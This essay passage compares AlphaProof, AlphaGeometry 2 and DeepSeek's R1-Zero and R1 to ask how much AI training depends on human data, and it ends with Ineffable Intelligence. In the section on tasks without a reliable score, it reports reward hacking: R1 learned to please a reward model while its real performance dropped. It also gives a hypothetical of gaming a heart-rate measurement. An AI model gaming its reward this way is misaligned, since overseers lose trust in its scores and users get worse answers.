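- It started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, according to Silver and Sutton.
- About a million of its practice problems began as ordinary mathematical problems, which a version of Google's Gemini model translated into Lean.
- People had built Lean and its library of formal mathematics, Mathlib. Google DeepMind writes that AlphaProof would not have been possible without them.
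- People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand.

AlphaProof then generated about a hundred million more proofs, or a thousand for every human proof. The 2016 AlphaGo had a similar mixture, with 160,000 human games and more than 31 million self-play games, or about 200 self-play games for every human game. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, and its use of human data is closer to AlphaGo's than to AlphaGo Zero's.

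Google DeepMind's announcement gives no result for a version trained without human proofs, so it doesn't show whether AlphaProof needed them. The human proofs very probably saved computation. A random game of Go always ends with a winner, but a random sequence of proof steps almost never ends in a proof, so an untrained program would have had almost nothing to learn from. Trying to disprove statements as well helps a little, because the program then has something to find even when a statement is false.

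The million problems took the place of an opponent. A Go program always starts from the same empty board, and its task gets harder as its opponent improves, but in mathematics someone has to pose problems of suitable difficulty. The translations had to be accurate in the Olympiad but not for this purpose, because even a mistranslated problem is an exact statement that the program can prove or disprove.

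AlphaGeometry 2 used fewer human examples. Google DeepMind trained its language model from scratch on artificially generated data, ten times as much as for the previous version, and paired it with a program that derives consequences by fixed rules. The combined system could solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor. Contest geometry is a small, closed field, so useful examples are probably easier to generate there than in the rest of mathematics.

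The commentary *AlphaProof and the IMO* notes that the problems AlphaProof failed to solve seemed to need more creativity, and questions whether such training produces more than "essentially straightforward solutions". But Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who marked the solutions, was very impressed that the program had found a non-obvious construction. In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode reached gold-medal level at the IMO with what Hassabis describes as an approach inspired by AlphaGo. This stronger result came from a general model trained on human writing, a broader base of human data than a Lean prover needs.

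### R1-Zero: trial and error on top of human text

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested the narrower question of whether a language model needs human examples of reasoning. Developers usually pretrain a model to predict text, then train it on example answers, and then use reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped the example answers when they trained R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

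They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books. They gave it questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic with answers that a computer could check. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. An answer earned a reward for being correct and another for using the required format. Each answer's reward r was then compared with the others in its group:

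$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training raised the probability of answers with a positive A and lowered that of answers with a negative A. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the reward, ignoring format, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

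If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Pretraining makes this less likely. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solved 15.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American high school mathematics competition. If every problem were equally hard for it, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed 93% of the time. An untrained network would produce random characters. Even if it could guess whole numbers between 0 and 999, the range of AIME answers, it would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, and the correct guess would contain no mathematics to reinforce.

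Guo and colleagues make the same point about their own model, whose pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. This let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the pretraining text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from other AI systems.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. But AlphaGo Zero learned only from its games, while R1-Zero had first been pretrained on text. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, R1-Zero's answers would have totaled about 350 billion tokens, or 2.4% of its pretraining text.

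The training also penalized R1-Zero for moving away from a reference version of the model. As in DeepNash's training, the researchers regularly replaced the reference with the latest version, in this case every 400 steps. The penalty therefore kept learning steady without tying R1-Zero to human text for long.

By the end, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. Its answers had become much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake", which mark a change of course, appeared five to seven times as often. Guo and colleagues see this as the model developing its own reasoning strategies. However, "wait" became common only after step 8,000. Around step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and both length and scores then jumped, so the new limit may explain part of the change.

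The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which Guo and colleagues price at 202,000 dollars. The GPU-hours exclude the base model's pretraining and are roughly eight times those of KataGo's 2019 run, which used different chips. People also had to write most of the questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, describes the source of the questions as unknown, though Guo and colleagues say the mathematical ones came only from competitions held before 2023.

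### R1-Zero compared with R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, R1, from the same base model.

R1's training started with a few thousand examples of reasoning written by R1-Zero rather than by people. The researchers kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 then went through reinforcement learning, supervised learning on about 800,000 examples, and more reinforcement learning. Roughly 600,000 of those examples were reasoning that an earlier stage of R1 had produced.

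R1 therefore learned mostly from machine reasoning in a style that people chose, so comparing it with R1-Zero can't show how much human reasoning helps. DeepSeek-V3 is a better comparison, because DeepSeek trained it from the same base in the usual way, with example answers followed by reinforcement learning. The table also includes R1 just after it learned from its starting examples. The scores are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating, which works like Elo.

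| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 after starting examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (short programs) | 1134 | 1444 | 1534 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 39.6 | 49.2 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
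| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was far ahead of V3 in mathematics and science, so a model pretrained on human text did not need human examples of reasoning to become good at reasoning. Part of the lead comes from computation during use, because R1-Zero writes hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers. V3 might also have improved if its training examples had contained long, careful reasoning. Guo and colleagues suggest this when they write that human solutions often leave out the steps where a person checks or reconsiders.

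Training R1 to write in a style people approve of may have lowered some of its scores. It scored 9 points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese olympiad, and 4 points lower on GPQA. Their scores on AIME differed by 2 points, which is less than one of the exam's 30 problems. But R1's training differed from R1-Zero's in many other ways, so none of these gaps isolates the effect of style. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, to stop it from mixing them. In a test on a smaller model, this reward left mathematics scores unchanged and slightly lowered programming scores.

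A few thousand starting examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. R1's whole training used about 41,000 GPU-hours, less than half of R1-Zero's. As with Go networks trained on a stronger program's games, part of the computation had already been done, in this case to train R1-Zero. DeepSeek did not publish a run that started from reasoning written by people, so whether human examples would have saved as much computation remains open.

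R1-Zero did much worse than V3 at following instructions and answering general requests. Solving mathematics problems can't teach a model what readers will find clear or useful, and those judgments have no checkable answers. DORA had a similar weakness when it played Diplomacy with humans.

### Programming and tasks without a reliable score

DeepSeek's programming results show how much reinforcement learning depends on attempts that can be scored quickly and reliably. Solutions to competition problems are short programs that a computer can test in moments, and R1's Codeforces rating was 895 points above V3's. Repairs to real software can also be scored by running the program's tests, but these take so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and R1 beat V3 by only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified.

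DeepSeek also needed tests to score the programs its model wrote. For more than 7,000 competition problems, it had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. It kept only the tests that known correct solutions passed, then chose those that caught incorrect solutions. The programming score thus depended on solutions that people had submitted to contest websites, whereas in Go the rules alone determine the winner.

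DeepSeek's researchers could score mathematics clearly when a question had a final answer, but they excluded proofs from the training questions because they had no good way to determine whether a proof in ordinary language was correct. AlphaProof avoids this problem by working in Lean, but someone has to translate the mathematics into that language.

For writing and general requests, DeepSeek used a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers is better, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had ranked. When reinforcement learning against this model ran for too long, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, because R1 was learning to score well with the reward model instead of to answer well, a problem called reward hacking. The researchers therefore limited such rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, and used human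 annotation to create examples for tasks without a reliable score. Guo and colleagues call scaling up pure reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

The rewards that Silver and Sutton propose would be harder to exploit than another network's ratings, but a system rewarded for improving a user's heart rate could still learn to improve the measurement without improving the user's health. Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting the reward whenever users are dissatisfied, but admit that this offers no guarantee.

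Real consequences also take time to observe, as in the drug trials Silver and Sutton mention. They count this delay as a safety benefit because it may slow AI self-improvement, but it limits how quickly their systems can learn. If one episode of experience lasted a day, a single user would need more than 13,000 years to supply as many episodes as AlphaGo Zero played games. A million users could supply them in five days, so the approach could work for a product with a very large audience. Those users would be a new source of human data, but the data would record what happened to them rather than what they would have done in the program's place.

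### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind and in early 2026 launched Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to go further than the essay. It wants to create a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, according to the press release *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* on Morningstar. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for the investor Sequoia, says there will be no pretraining. Another investor, Index Ventures, says in *The Superlearner* that the system should eventually rediscover language, science and mathematics.

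In April the company raised 1.1 billion dollars at a valuation of 5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, noted that the company had no product. By September it had hired six senior people whom it calls cofounders, four of them from DeepMind.

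Ineffable plans to do without pretraining, which AlphaProof and R1-Zero both used, so neither is evidence that the plan will work, although Silver and Sutton cite both in their essay. The relevant evidence comes from games, and it is mixed. AlphaStar, on which three of the new cofounders worked, stayed weak without human data. Programs for Stratego and Generals.io needed none, but they had very fast simulators. Ineffable would need a similarly fast simulator of something much closer to the real world, or a learning method that needs far fewer attempts.

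Hassabis, who still runs DeepMind, expects general AI to combine AlphaGo's search and planning with Gemini's models of the world, which learned partly from human data. On present evidence this approach is more likely to work, since the strongest results outside games have all come from such combinations. But that evidence doesn't settle Silver's objection that human data might limit what these systems eventually achieve.

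In a reply to Silver and Sutton, the essay *The Shape of the Ask* points out that learning without human data is also harder when other people are involved. A system could in principle rediscover mathematics alone, because a theorem is true whoever proves it, and it could rediscover physics by experiment. But words are conventions, like those that self-play failed to find in Diplomacy. A superlearner might invent a language that worked well among its own copies, but it would still have to learn ours from us. The experiment with simulated driving suggests that this might not take much data.
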